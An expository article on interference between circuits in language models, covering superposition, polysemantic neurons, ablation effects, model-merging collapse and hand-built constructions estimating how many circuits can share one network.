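# Interference between neural network components that share representational dimensions

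## What do the circuits of a language model share?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses a single set of weights for everything it does, including making verbs agree with their subjects, adding numbers, recalling capital cities and copying names from earlier in the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, can often trace one of these abilities to a small part of the network, which they call a circuit. Many circuits share vectors, neurons and weights, so the activity or weights of one circuit can change what another computes. This effect is called interference.

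Combining abilities in one model, or removing one, can damage others. Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a model into one model without further training. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B separately on eight language tasks and averaged the weights of the resulting copies. The copy trained for WNLI, a small test of what a pronoun refers to, had answered 78.9% of the questions correctly. The averaged model answered only 19.7% correctly, even though each question has just two possible answers. On sentiment classification, it lost 1.5 points. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that deleting the circuit for one task can harm an unrelated task about as much as deleting the unrelated task's own circuit.

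Whether interference explains both results depends on what the circuits share, and "share" can mean several different things.

### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention heads of a layer move information from one token position to another, and its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) passes the vector at each position through a wide row of neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the whole stack by way of the vector that connects these parts, the residual stream. Each token position has one. It starts out as the embedding of the token, and every head and MLP block reads it through a linear map and adds its own output to it. After layer i the stream is therefore a running sum,

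rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ,

where aᵢ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and mᵢ the output of its MLP block. A contribution stays in the sum until some later component writes its negative.

The residual stream has a fixed width, from a few hundred dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, which is small relative to the number of components that use it. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one, and about as many neurons in later layers have to read from the same vector. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads could use entirely separate parts of the stream, but the architecture doesn't require them to.

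### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as that the text is in French. Most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space. On this account an activation vector h is a weighted sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present. The field has no agreed definition beyond this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and held to one of them only loosely, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, list findings that a single direction does not capture, among them quantities that vary along a curve. For features that do behave like directions, the account is precise enough to calculate with.

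A later component can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. If every other feature's direction is perpendicular to wᵢ, the result depends only on fᵢ. But a space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, and text plausibly has many more properties worth representing than a model has dimensions. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. The dot product with wᵢ then also includes a contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to wᵢ. The size of this interference depends on the angles between the directions and on which features are active together.

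Training can produce this arrangement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it kept all five, spread around the plane like the corners of a pentagon. Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no features. h is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and leave h at zero, the same value as when neither is present.

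Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition in a set of features by two conditions. Each feature must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and some decoder must be able to recover the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition excludes cases where directions overlap so much that no decoder can separate the features, because the network has then lost the information.

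Researchers have to estimate a trained model's features, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a small number of active features in a large dictionary. The dictionary can split one of the model's features into several entries.

### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports many such neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models, an open family made for research. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. Such a neuron alone gives the rest of the network an ambiguous signal, but several together can give a clearer one. For example, three polysemantic neurons in one layer all respond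 to "social security", and the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

From here it is a short step to treating polysemanticity and superposition as one phenomenon, and the step is wrong. Take two neurons, A and B, and two features. Let the first feature point along (1, 1)/√2 and the second along (−1, 1)/√2. The activations are then

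A = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and B = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons change with both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are perpendicular, so (A + B)/√2 recovers f₁ exactly, with no contribution from f₂. Shi and colleagues describe this as a code with one neuron per feature, rotated by 45 degrees. Two dimensions are enough to keep two features separate. Polysemanticity depends on how the features lie relative to the neuron axes, while superposition depends on how they lie relative to one another.

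Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and only the angles between features matter. In an MLP block, however, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives each neuron's axis a meaning.

Polysemantic neurons appear even in small models with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, because random initialisation can put several features on the same neuron and training can leave them there. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list three competing explanations for polysemantic neurons: orthogonal features that aren't aligned with individual neurons, redundancy caused by noise in training, and superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how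 much each contributes in a trained model. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that features overlap.

### Circuits at four levels of detail

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that carries out a task. The researcher chooses what counts as a part. The coarsest choice is whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 of these. The parts can also be individual MLP neurons, of which the same models have between 229,376 and 350,208. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that just 100 to 200 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers use features, usually the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder.

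Individual weights are the finest level and the hardest to work with in ordinary models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by training models in which most weights are zero. The task circuits in these models were roughly sixteen times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction loss.

Researchers find out what depends on a part of a model by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring what gets worse. When Gurnee and colleagues set one French-detecting neuron to zero in each of two Pythia models, prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion.

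### Three kinds of sharing

Two circuits may use the same feature or component for the same purpose. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the prompt mentions two people and repeats the name of the one giving a present, and the model has to supply the other name. In the other, the prompt lists objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to control which candidate a group of "mover" heads copies to the output. Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 appear in both.

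The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and some heads that help with the name task were active but unhelpful in the colour task. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from their role in the name circuit. Tasks can also share what the heads write. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, traced a mechanism that suppresses items in a context and found it in many kinds of retrieval. Deleting a reused part harms every task that needs it, even without interference.

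**Different features in non-orthogonal directions.** Here the circuits need different information, but the directions that carry it overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. The direction it learned for "December" partly aligns with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of "December" increases the network's reconstruction of "Christmas". This usually helps because the two words tend to occur together. Overlap can therefore be useful, but it helps less reliably on data whose correlations differ from those in the training data.

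**Circuits can share neurons or weights that carry different features.** For example, one Pythia neuron fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Features that share neurons or weights can still be orthogonal, as in the two-neuron example, and then they do not interfere with each other while the network is intact. Setting neuron A to zero, however, makes the formula that returned f₁ return (f₁ + f₂)/2, so the ablation creates a mixture of features that the intact network did not have.

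These cases often occur together. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features, and some of those features will also overlap.

### Why an overlap score leaves the kind open

Researchers usually compare two circuits by counting the components they share. Some earlier studies took a high count as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that two tasks can rely on different features inside the same head or MLP block, so a shared component may not do the same job in both circuits. Comparing neurons instead reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a polysemantic neuron can belong to two circuits for unrelated reasons.

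Comparing lists of features has the opposite weakness, because it can miss interference between circuits. If the dictionary is good, a feature that appears in both lists is fair evidence of reuse. But a circuit that uses "December" and a circuit that uses "Christmas" may have no listed features in common, and so score zero, even though each changes what the other reads.

The overlap score also depends on the method used to find the circuits. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of heads and blocks, the circuits that two standard methods found for the same task scored only 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks scored 0.56. Distinguishing the kinds of sharing requires measuring the angles between feature directions and intervening to test whether a shared component does the same job in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues ran such a test on a few attention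 heads. Li and Subramani left to later work whether the MLP blocks that dominate many of the circuits they compared do the same job across tasks.

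## How does overlap cause errors when circuits are combined or one is removed?

Suppose that one circuit writes a feature into the residual stream along a direction a, and another circuit writes a different feature along b. Let both directions have length 1. If the first feature is present at strength 1 and the second at strength s, the stream holds h = a + s b. A neuron in a later layer that needs the first feature takes the dot product of h with a, which gives

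a·h = 1 + s(a·b).

The correct value is 1, so the error is s(a·b), the strength of the second feature times the overlap between the two directions. If the strength is 2, the neuron's value is 1.6 with an overlap of 0.3 and 0.4 with an overlap of −0.3.

Adding the second circuit to a model that had only the first changes the reading from 1 to 1 + s(a·b), and removing it changes the reading back to 1. Either change can cause errors, because the rest of the network was fitted to the readings that occurred during training.

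All of this follows algebraically if activations are weighted sums of feature directions. Experiments are needed to measure the size of a·b in a trained model and the effect of a wrong reading on the model's output.

### How large the error usually is

The overlap between random directions gives a baseline. If we rotate the space so that a lies along the first axis, the overlap a·b is the first coordinate of b. The squares of b's d coordinates sum to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or 0.016, in a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

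One such overlap hardly matters, but many features are active at once. Suppose k other features are active at strength 1. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel. The variances add up to k/d, so the typical total error is √(k/d). With d = 4,096 and k = 100, this is 0.16. If all hundred overlaps had the same sign, the total would be about 1.6, which is larger than the signal.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derived these variances and showed that, for random directions, the probability that the error exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2k). Vompa describes the link between these guarantees and real language models as speculative, since training need not produce random directions.

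Some evidence suggests that the baseline has the right scale. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that squared overlaps should shrink in proportion to 1/d when a model packs many vectors into d dimensions, and four families of open language models matched the prediction. The prediction is about averages, though, and a particular pair such as "December" and "Christmas" can overlap far more than two random directions would. Overlaps with a consistent sign also do not cancel.

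### Filtering with a threshold

An error of 0.16 does no damage if the neuron ignores small inputs. Toy models of superposition achieve this with a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, together with a negative bias that acts as a threshold. Let the neuron output

ReLU(a·h − 0.4),

and let a·b = 0.3. If b alone is present at strength 1, the reading is 0.3 and the neuron stays silent. At strength 2 the reading is 0.6, and the neuron outputs 0.2 even though its own feature is absent.

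The filter also weakens feature a itself. When a alone is present at strength 1, the output is 0.6 instead of 1, and at strength 0.4 or below the output is 0. Larger weights can make up for this shrinkage. In the pentagon arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found, the trained network had lengthened its feature directions to offset the negative bias. But the filter doesn't remove interference when a is present. With both features at strength 1, the neuron outputs 0.9 instead of 0.6, so the whole error of 0.3 remains in the output.

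A threshold that is right for one number of active features can be wrong for another. According to Vompa, a threshold separates present features from absent ones when it lies above the largest reading of any absent feature and below the smallest reading of any present one. With 100,000 features in the 4,096-dimensional stream, 100 of them active at strength 1, and errors treated as normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 would let about 70 absent features through. Raising it to 0.8 would stop nearly all of those, but about 10 of the 100 active features would then fall below it. Joining another circuit increases the number of active features and spreads all the readings further, but the trained thresholds do not change.

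Most current models also rescale the stream to a fixed length before a layer reads it. As Vompa points out, rescaling multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio does not change, but it can still change whether a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose 100 features are active along mutually perpendicular directions, all at strength 1, so the stream has length 10. Adding ten more perpendicular features of the same strength increases the length to about 10.5, and after rescaling every earlier reading is about 5% lower. Combining circuits can therefore weaken a feature even if it overlaps with no other feature.

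### Sparsity and co-activation

Whether two overlapping features cause errors depends heavily on how often they are active together. For example, suppose three features are represented by unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5, and each feature has a ReLU reader with no threshold.

| Strengths of the three features | Readings | Outputs after ReLU |
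|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 1.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the errors it causes in the other two readers are negative and the ReLU removes them. Two equally active features are each recovered at half strength. If one is twice as strong as the other, the weaker one is read as zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the stream is the same as when none is active. Shi and colleagues work through the one-feature and three-feature cases and note that no decoder could distinguish all three features being equally active from none being active.

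If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, at least one is active on about 3% of inputs and two or more on about 0.03%. The readers therefore make a mistake on about 1% of the inputs where any feature is active, and the network stores three features in two dimensions. Training tends to take advantage of how rarely features occur together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, interference developed between features that never occurred together, and it was usually negative. Features that often occurred together ended up perpendicular if there was room.

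Whether two features can share dimensions with few errors depends on how often they appear together in the inputs. For example, one circuit might use the first feature and another the second, and a combined model might run both circuits on the same inputs, so that the two features always appear together. Each feature is still active on 1% of inputs, but both are now active on 1 in 100 inputs instead of 1 in 10,000. The half-strength readings that occur when both are active therefore become a hundred times as common, even though no direction or weight has changed. Joining circuits in a real language model may also bring together features that rarely appeared together in training, but this is a further hypothesis and will hold only for some pairs of circuits.

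*Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the term "incidental interference" for overlap between features that rarely or never occur together. Ordinary tests of the original model may not detect this interference because they seldom activate both features at once.

Changing which features are active together can also cause errors by removing useful interference. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network still explained more than half of the variation in whether each word occurred in new passages, but almost none when the word appeared alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. Removing the components that write those surrounding words would therefore weaken the reconstruction of "Beatles" too,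 even if its direction and the component that reads it stayed the same.

### Why training together helps

So far each neuron has read along the same direction that the feature is written in. Training can choose a better one. Write c for the overlap a·b, and let the neuron read along

v = (a − c b)/(1 − c²).

Multiplying out gives v·a = 1 and v·b = 0. The neuron now reads exactly 1 however strong the second feature is, although a and b overlap as much as before. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng make the general point in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026): a linear map can read the features only if each feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the network reads the other features, but the feature directions need not be nearly perpendicular to one another.

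The correction slightly amplifies noise from elsewhere, because v is longer than a (by about 5% when c = 0.3). Also, in d dimensions a single reader can be exactly perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions, far fewer than the number of features a model is thought to represent. Still, the correction allows training to remove the errors that matter most.

Training can only do this for features that are present while it runs. If a separately trained circuit later adds a third feature along a direction e, then v·e can take any value. Thresholds have the same limitation, because training sets them according to the noise present at the time.

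Sometimes a separate component makes the correction. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of many inputs with too few neurons, and found pairs of neurons in which one corrects the other's error. The first neuron serves two features unequally. In their illustration, it has input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, its activation is 2, so it adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. The second neuron subtracts enough from the second output to make it negative, and the final ReLU turns it into zero. Deleting the second neuron brings back the error of 4. An ablation experiment might suggest that this neuron is part of the circuit for the second feature, when it stops the first feature from interfering with the second.

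An older image-recognition experiment also shows that parts of a network can depend on having been trained together. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained eight-layer network fixed, reset the upper layers to random values and retrained them on the original task. Performance fell when the split was in the middle of the network, especially after layers 4 and 5. They concluded that neighbouring layers contained "fragile co-adapted features", which the upper layers could not relearn alone. The experiment doesn't show whether overlapping directions caused this dependence.

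Separately trained networks can differ in which features overlap, and how much they differ depends on their training data. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained ten small classifiers in each of several settings and compared which pairs of features overlapped. The overlap patterns of different networks had a correlation of only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80 to 0.92 when the inputs had a shared overall correlation structure. A circuit moved between networks trained on uncorrelated inputs would therefore be exposed to different interference from that in its original network. Copies fine-tuned from a single base model probably have less of this problem because they inherit most of their directions from it, but the updates that fine-tuning adds to each copy can still interfere with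 each other.

### Removing a neuron or a direction

The least disruptive way to remove the second circuit is to stop it from writing b. The reading of the first feature then changes from 1 + s(a·b) to 1, and the direction a is unchanged. The results differ when researchers delete something that other circuits also use, as they often do.

As the earlier two-neuron example showed, deleting a neuron can mix features that were perpendicular. To see how much each feature loses, take two features with directions A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, −0.8), and leave the neurons' nonlinearity aside. The directions are perpendicular, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Now delete neuron 1. What remains of the directions is (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.8), while the readers still use the old A and B. Three numbers change:

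- The reading of A, when A alone is active at strength 1, falls from 1 to 0.6² = 0.36.
- The reading of B, when B alone is active, falls from 1 to 0.8² = 0.64.
- Each feature now adds 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.48 to the other's reading, where it used to add nothing.

If both features are active at strength 1, the reader for A gets 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12. A ReLU would set that to zero, erasing feature A. The directions were perpendicular only because two products in their dot product cancelled, and the deletion removed one of them.

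Setting the neuron to its average value instead of zero adds a constant to each reading. This corrects the readings on average but doesn't change the factors 0.36 and 0.64 or the new overlap of −0.48.

Researchers can also delete a whole direction b, by subtracting from the stream whatever component it has along b. A feature written along a then becomes a − (a·b)b, and its own reader gets

1 − (a·b)².

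With an overlap of 0.3, deleting b's direction reduces the reading of a from 1 to 0.91. A neuron with a threshold of 0.4 would then output 0.51 instead of 0.6, so a 9% loss in the reading becomes a 15% loss in the output. The strength of b doesn't affect this result, because the deletion removes b entirely. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the reading falls by only one part in 4,096 on average.

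Deleting a neuron is the same operation applied to the neuron's axis. A has an overlap of 0.8 with the axis of neuron 1, so deleting that neuron again reduces A's overlap with itself to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Deleting a direction also changes the overlap between two features by subtracting the product of their overlaps with that direction. A and B start with an overlap of 0, and B has an overlap of 0.6 with the axis, so their overlap becomes 0 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.48.

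According to these formulas, deleting one feature's direction should do little damage to other features that are nearly perpendicular to it. Deleting a neuron should do a lot of damage if several features have much of their weight on it, but almost none if each feature is spread thinly over thousands of neurons. Perpendicular features are unaffected when only a feature's own direction is deleted, so *Spectral Superposition* goes too far in describing the disturbance of other features as inevitable whenever one is modified. But Elhage and colleagues are right that under superposition nobody can remove features one at a time, even with their directions known, because each deletion also removes part of every feature that overlaps with the deleted direction.

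### Error correction in later layers

The algebra doesn't show how a wrong reading affects the output. Later layers may repair the error, leaving the output unchanged, or the error may grow from layer to layer. Trained language models seem to absorb small disturbances. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues gradually moved the residual stream from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed within large regions, then changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper as training went on.

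If this is a defence against interference, it should damp random mixtures of features while letting single features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. They estimated feature directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and pushed the stream at an early layer towards one direction, another, or a mixture of the two. They then measured how large a push was needed to substantially change activations near the end of the model. They summarised the result with an exponent p, which equals 2 if the model responds only to the overall size of a push and exceeds 2 if single features have more effect than their mixtures.

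The median p was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts and close to 2 for random directions. This difference is small in practice. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two features needs to be only about 5% larger than either feature alone to have the same effect. The true p may be higher, because the estimated directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the real ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the stable regions might come from general robustness unrelated to correcting interference.

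Language models process unfamiliar activations differently from familiar ones, even when their statistics match. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed real activations, and artificial ones with the same mean and covariance, through the layers of three models. The real activations usually grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer, a cutoff on this growth separated the two almost perfectly. After further layers, the artificial activations began to grow like real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual error correction.

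Such a mechanism might repair the small errors that come from joining two circuits, but it might also make large errors worse. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region of activation space for refusing a request and another for complying. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If interference carried an activation across a boundary like that, later layers would correct it towards the wrong answer. The experiment used a deliberate push along a known direction, so the idea that overlap between joined circuits ever pushes that hard is still a hypothesis.

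## How many circuits can share one network?

If circuits can share neurons with some error, one network can hold more of them than if each needed its own neurons. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel tried to calculate how many. They chose the weights of a large network by hand so that it would imitate many small ones, and estimated the errors. Part of the calculation was wrong, and a corrected construction followed in 2025. Results like these show what some choice of weights could achieve, but not that training finds such weights or that language models contain them.

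### Placing small circuits in a large network

In the corrected construction, each of the T circuits is a small MLP with d neurons per layer. The large network has D neurons per layer, fewer than the Td it would need to give every circuit its own neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input, and all the neurons of an inactive circuit should be at zero. For example, let D = 4,096, d = 16 and z = 4. If each circuit had its own neurons, 4,096/16 = 256 circuits would fit.

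The construction divides each large layer into d blocks, here 16 blocks of 256 neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, and this arrangement keeps them from interfering with each other. The construction copies each small neuron onto S different large neurons in its block.

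An embedding matrix Eₜ records where circuit t sits. It has D rows and d columns, with a 1 wherever a large neuron holds a copy of a small one and 0 elsewhere. The unembedding matrix Uₜ = Eₜᵀ/S reads the circuit back by averaging the S copies. If wₜ are the circuit's own weights, the weights of the large network at layer l are

Wˡ = Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹.

Each term reads one circuit's activations from the previous layer, applies that circuit's weights, and writes the result to the circuit's positions in the next layer.

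Two circuits may share at most one neuron in each block. Suppose a small neuron has S = 6 copies and should be at zero, but an active circuit puts an activation of 1 on one of them. The average over the copies is then 1/6, whereas it would be 1 if the two circuits shared all six. A circuit may share a neuron with all z active circuits at once, so the worst error of this kind is about z/S.

More copies therefore give more protection, but they leave room for fewer circuits. A block of 256 neurons contains 32,640 pairs, and under the sharing rule no two circuits can use the same pair. A circuit with six copies uses 15 pairs, so at most 2,176 circuits fit. With four copies, it uses 6 pairs, so at most 5,440 fit.

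The construction also requires the neurons of an inactive circuit to stay at zero when a small error reaches the circuit's input, which a negative bias can ensure. The error estimates assume that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, so that errors from many circuits partly cancel.

### Three sources of error

The error in a circuit is the difference between what Uₜ reads from the large network and what the small circuit would have computed alone. It has three parts.

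**Embedding overlap** is the direct leak from active circuits into others that share their neurons. Two circuits that each occupy S of the D/d neurons in a block share S²d/D neurons on average, and each shared neuron adds a squared error of 1/S². Each active circuit therefore adds a mean squared error of d/D, regardless of S. In the example, this is 1/256. Four active circuits cause a typical error of √(4/256), or about 0.13, in an inactive circuit. Only three other circuits interfere with an active circuit, so its typical error is about 0.11. Both figures assume activations of size 1.

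**Propagation error** comes from the previous layer. An inactive feature adds nothing to an activation vector, but the weights of an inactive circuit remain in W. When a small error leaks into the circuit, these weights carry it to the circuit's neurons in the next layer. The noise tolerance keeps most of those neurons at zero, but some also belong to active circuits and are already on, so the noise passes through them.

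One inactive circuit contributes little, but there are nearly T of them. Each has a mean squared error of zd/D, and an active circuit picks up a fraction d/D of it. Adding up T such contributions gives a typical error of

√(T · zd/D · d/D) = √(zTd²/D²).

With 1,024 circuits in the example, this is 0.25, more than twice the error of 0.11 in the first layer. Noise in active circuits then accumulates, reaching about 0.35 in the third layer, while noise in inactive circuits stays about the same.

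This error, the largest in the construction, first appears in the second layer because the first layer's inputs can be placed without error. An experiment with a single layer of neurons therefore misses it.

**ReLU activation error** occurs when interference switches a neuron on or off. If a neuron's input should be −0.1 and interference adds 0.3, the output is 0.2 instead of 0. If the input should be 0.1 and interference subtracts 0.3, the output is 0 instead of 0.1. In both cases the error is smaller than the interference that caused it. The estimates of the other two parts already count the full interference, so this part adds nothing to the total.

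The 2024 version was wrong about how errors pass between layers. A commenter on *Circuits in Superposition* calculated the same noise for one layer but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. If noise could pass through every neuron, each layer would multiply it by √(Td/D). In the example, this factor is 2 for 1,024 circuits, so the noise would be about a thousand times as large after ten layers. The corrected construction avoids this by preventing noise from passing through most neurons. It also rearranges the circuits at every layer, so that the same ones do not keep sharing neurons.

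### From the errors to a capacity

For the average error to stay small, √(zTd²/D²) must be small. In the example it is 0.5 with 4,096 circuits and reaches 1, the size of the signal, with 16,384. But a network whose average circuit works may still contain circuits that fail on some inputs. Keeping every circuit accurate on every permitted input requires √(z²T log(T) d²/D²) to be small, which gives a capacity of order

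T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

up to logarithms. For D = 4,096, d = 16 and z = 4, this is 65,536/16 = 4,096 circuits, sixteen times the 256 that fit with separate neurons.

The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Keeping the logarithm and setting the unknown constants to 1 would reduce it to about 600. The advantage of sharing also depends heavily on z. With 16 circuits active at once, the formula gives 256 circuits, the same as with separate neurons.

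A circuit has about d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the formula implies that the circuits together cannot have more weights than the network. This was the main conclusion of the 2024 post, and the correction did not change it.

The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with width, much faster than the number of circuits, because the probability that random overlaps push a reading past a fixed threshold falls exponentially. For groups of d features, with z groups active at once, the estimated number of groups a layer can store is of order e^(D/8zd)/d. Doubling D squares the exponential factor but only quadruples the capacity for circuits. The exponent is only 8 in the example, so the gap between the two capacities becomes large only in wider networks. At D = 16,384 the estimates are about 5 trillion groups of features and 65,536 circuits.

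### A hand-coded test

In December 2025, the researchers who had corrected the construction tested it on circuits that rotate a two-dimensional vector, each by its own angle. A plain rotation does not ignore noise, since it turns a small error into another small error. They therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator, a number that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if not, and made the rotation conditional on it. Two neurons apply a step function to the indicator at every layer,

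ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which returns 0 when α is below 0.25 and 1 when it is above 0.75. The other two neurons hold the vector, so d = 4.

The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 circuits with separate neurons. The researchers put in 557 circuits, with six copies of each small neuron, and had each active circuit perform five rotations in a row. They compared the errors with the errors from guessing the average vector.

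| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which all 557 circuits beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The construction works, but for far fewer circuits than one might expect from the capacity formula. With one circuit active, D²/(z²d²) is 62,500. The error estimates were accurate while the errors were small. In later layers, however, noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have been off. Those neurons let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. The researchers call this cascade a "seizure", and it usually began in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

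They judged that the theory held when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. For their network, this means fewer than 250 circuits, so sharing gave no advantage over separate neurons. In the example with D = 4,096, the same threshold would allow about 260 circuits, against 256 with separate neurons. The threshold may differ for other kinds of circuit, and the limit it implies grows with the square of D/d, so wider networks would benefit more. Still, the test suggests that the advantage of sharing may be small at realistic sizes.

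Extra layers that clean up errors could help, but they work best when the correct values come from a short list, as the on-indicators do. A rotated vector can point in any direction, so there is nothing to round it to. Another option is to limit how many circuits run at once. Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a construction with no error when exactly one circuit is active.

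These difficulties make it unclear how language models can store so many facts. The researchers suspect that many of the computations are not independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" lead to the same answer, so one set of neurons could serve both. The capacity limit for independent circuits would not apply to this kind of reuse.

### Computing with yes-or-no features

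Two earlier results concern features that are always 0 or 1. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues considered a network that must report, for every pair of inputs, whether both are present. The obvious solution is one neuron per pair, so 1,000 inputs need 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it responds only if at least two inputs in the subset are present. A later layer checks whether inputs i and j are both present by averaging the neurons connected to both. Other inputs sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but the averaging keeps the error small when few inputs are present at once.

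For deeper networks, Hänni and colleagues alternate such layers with layers that round the results back towards 0 or 1. A network of width n can then imitate logic circuits of width about n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible fraction of permitted inputs. These factors matter in practice, as Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs, one of those in the width required for the single-layer version is about 25 billion.

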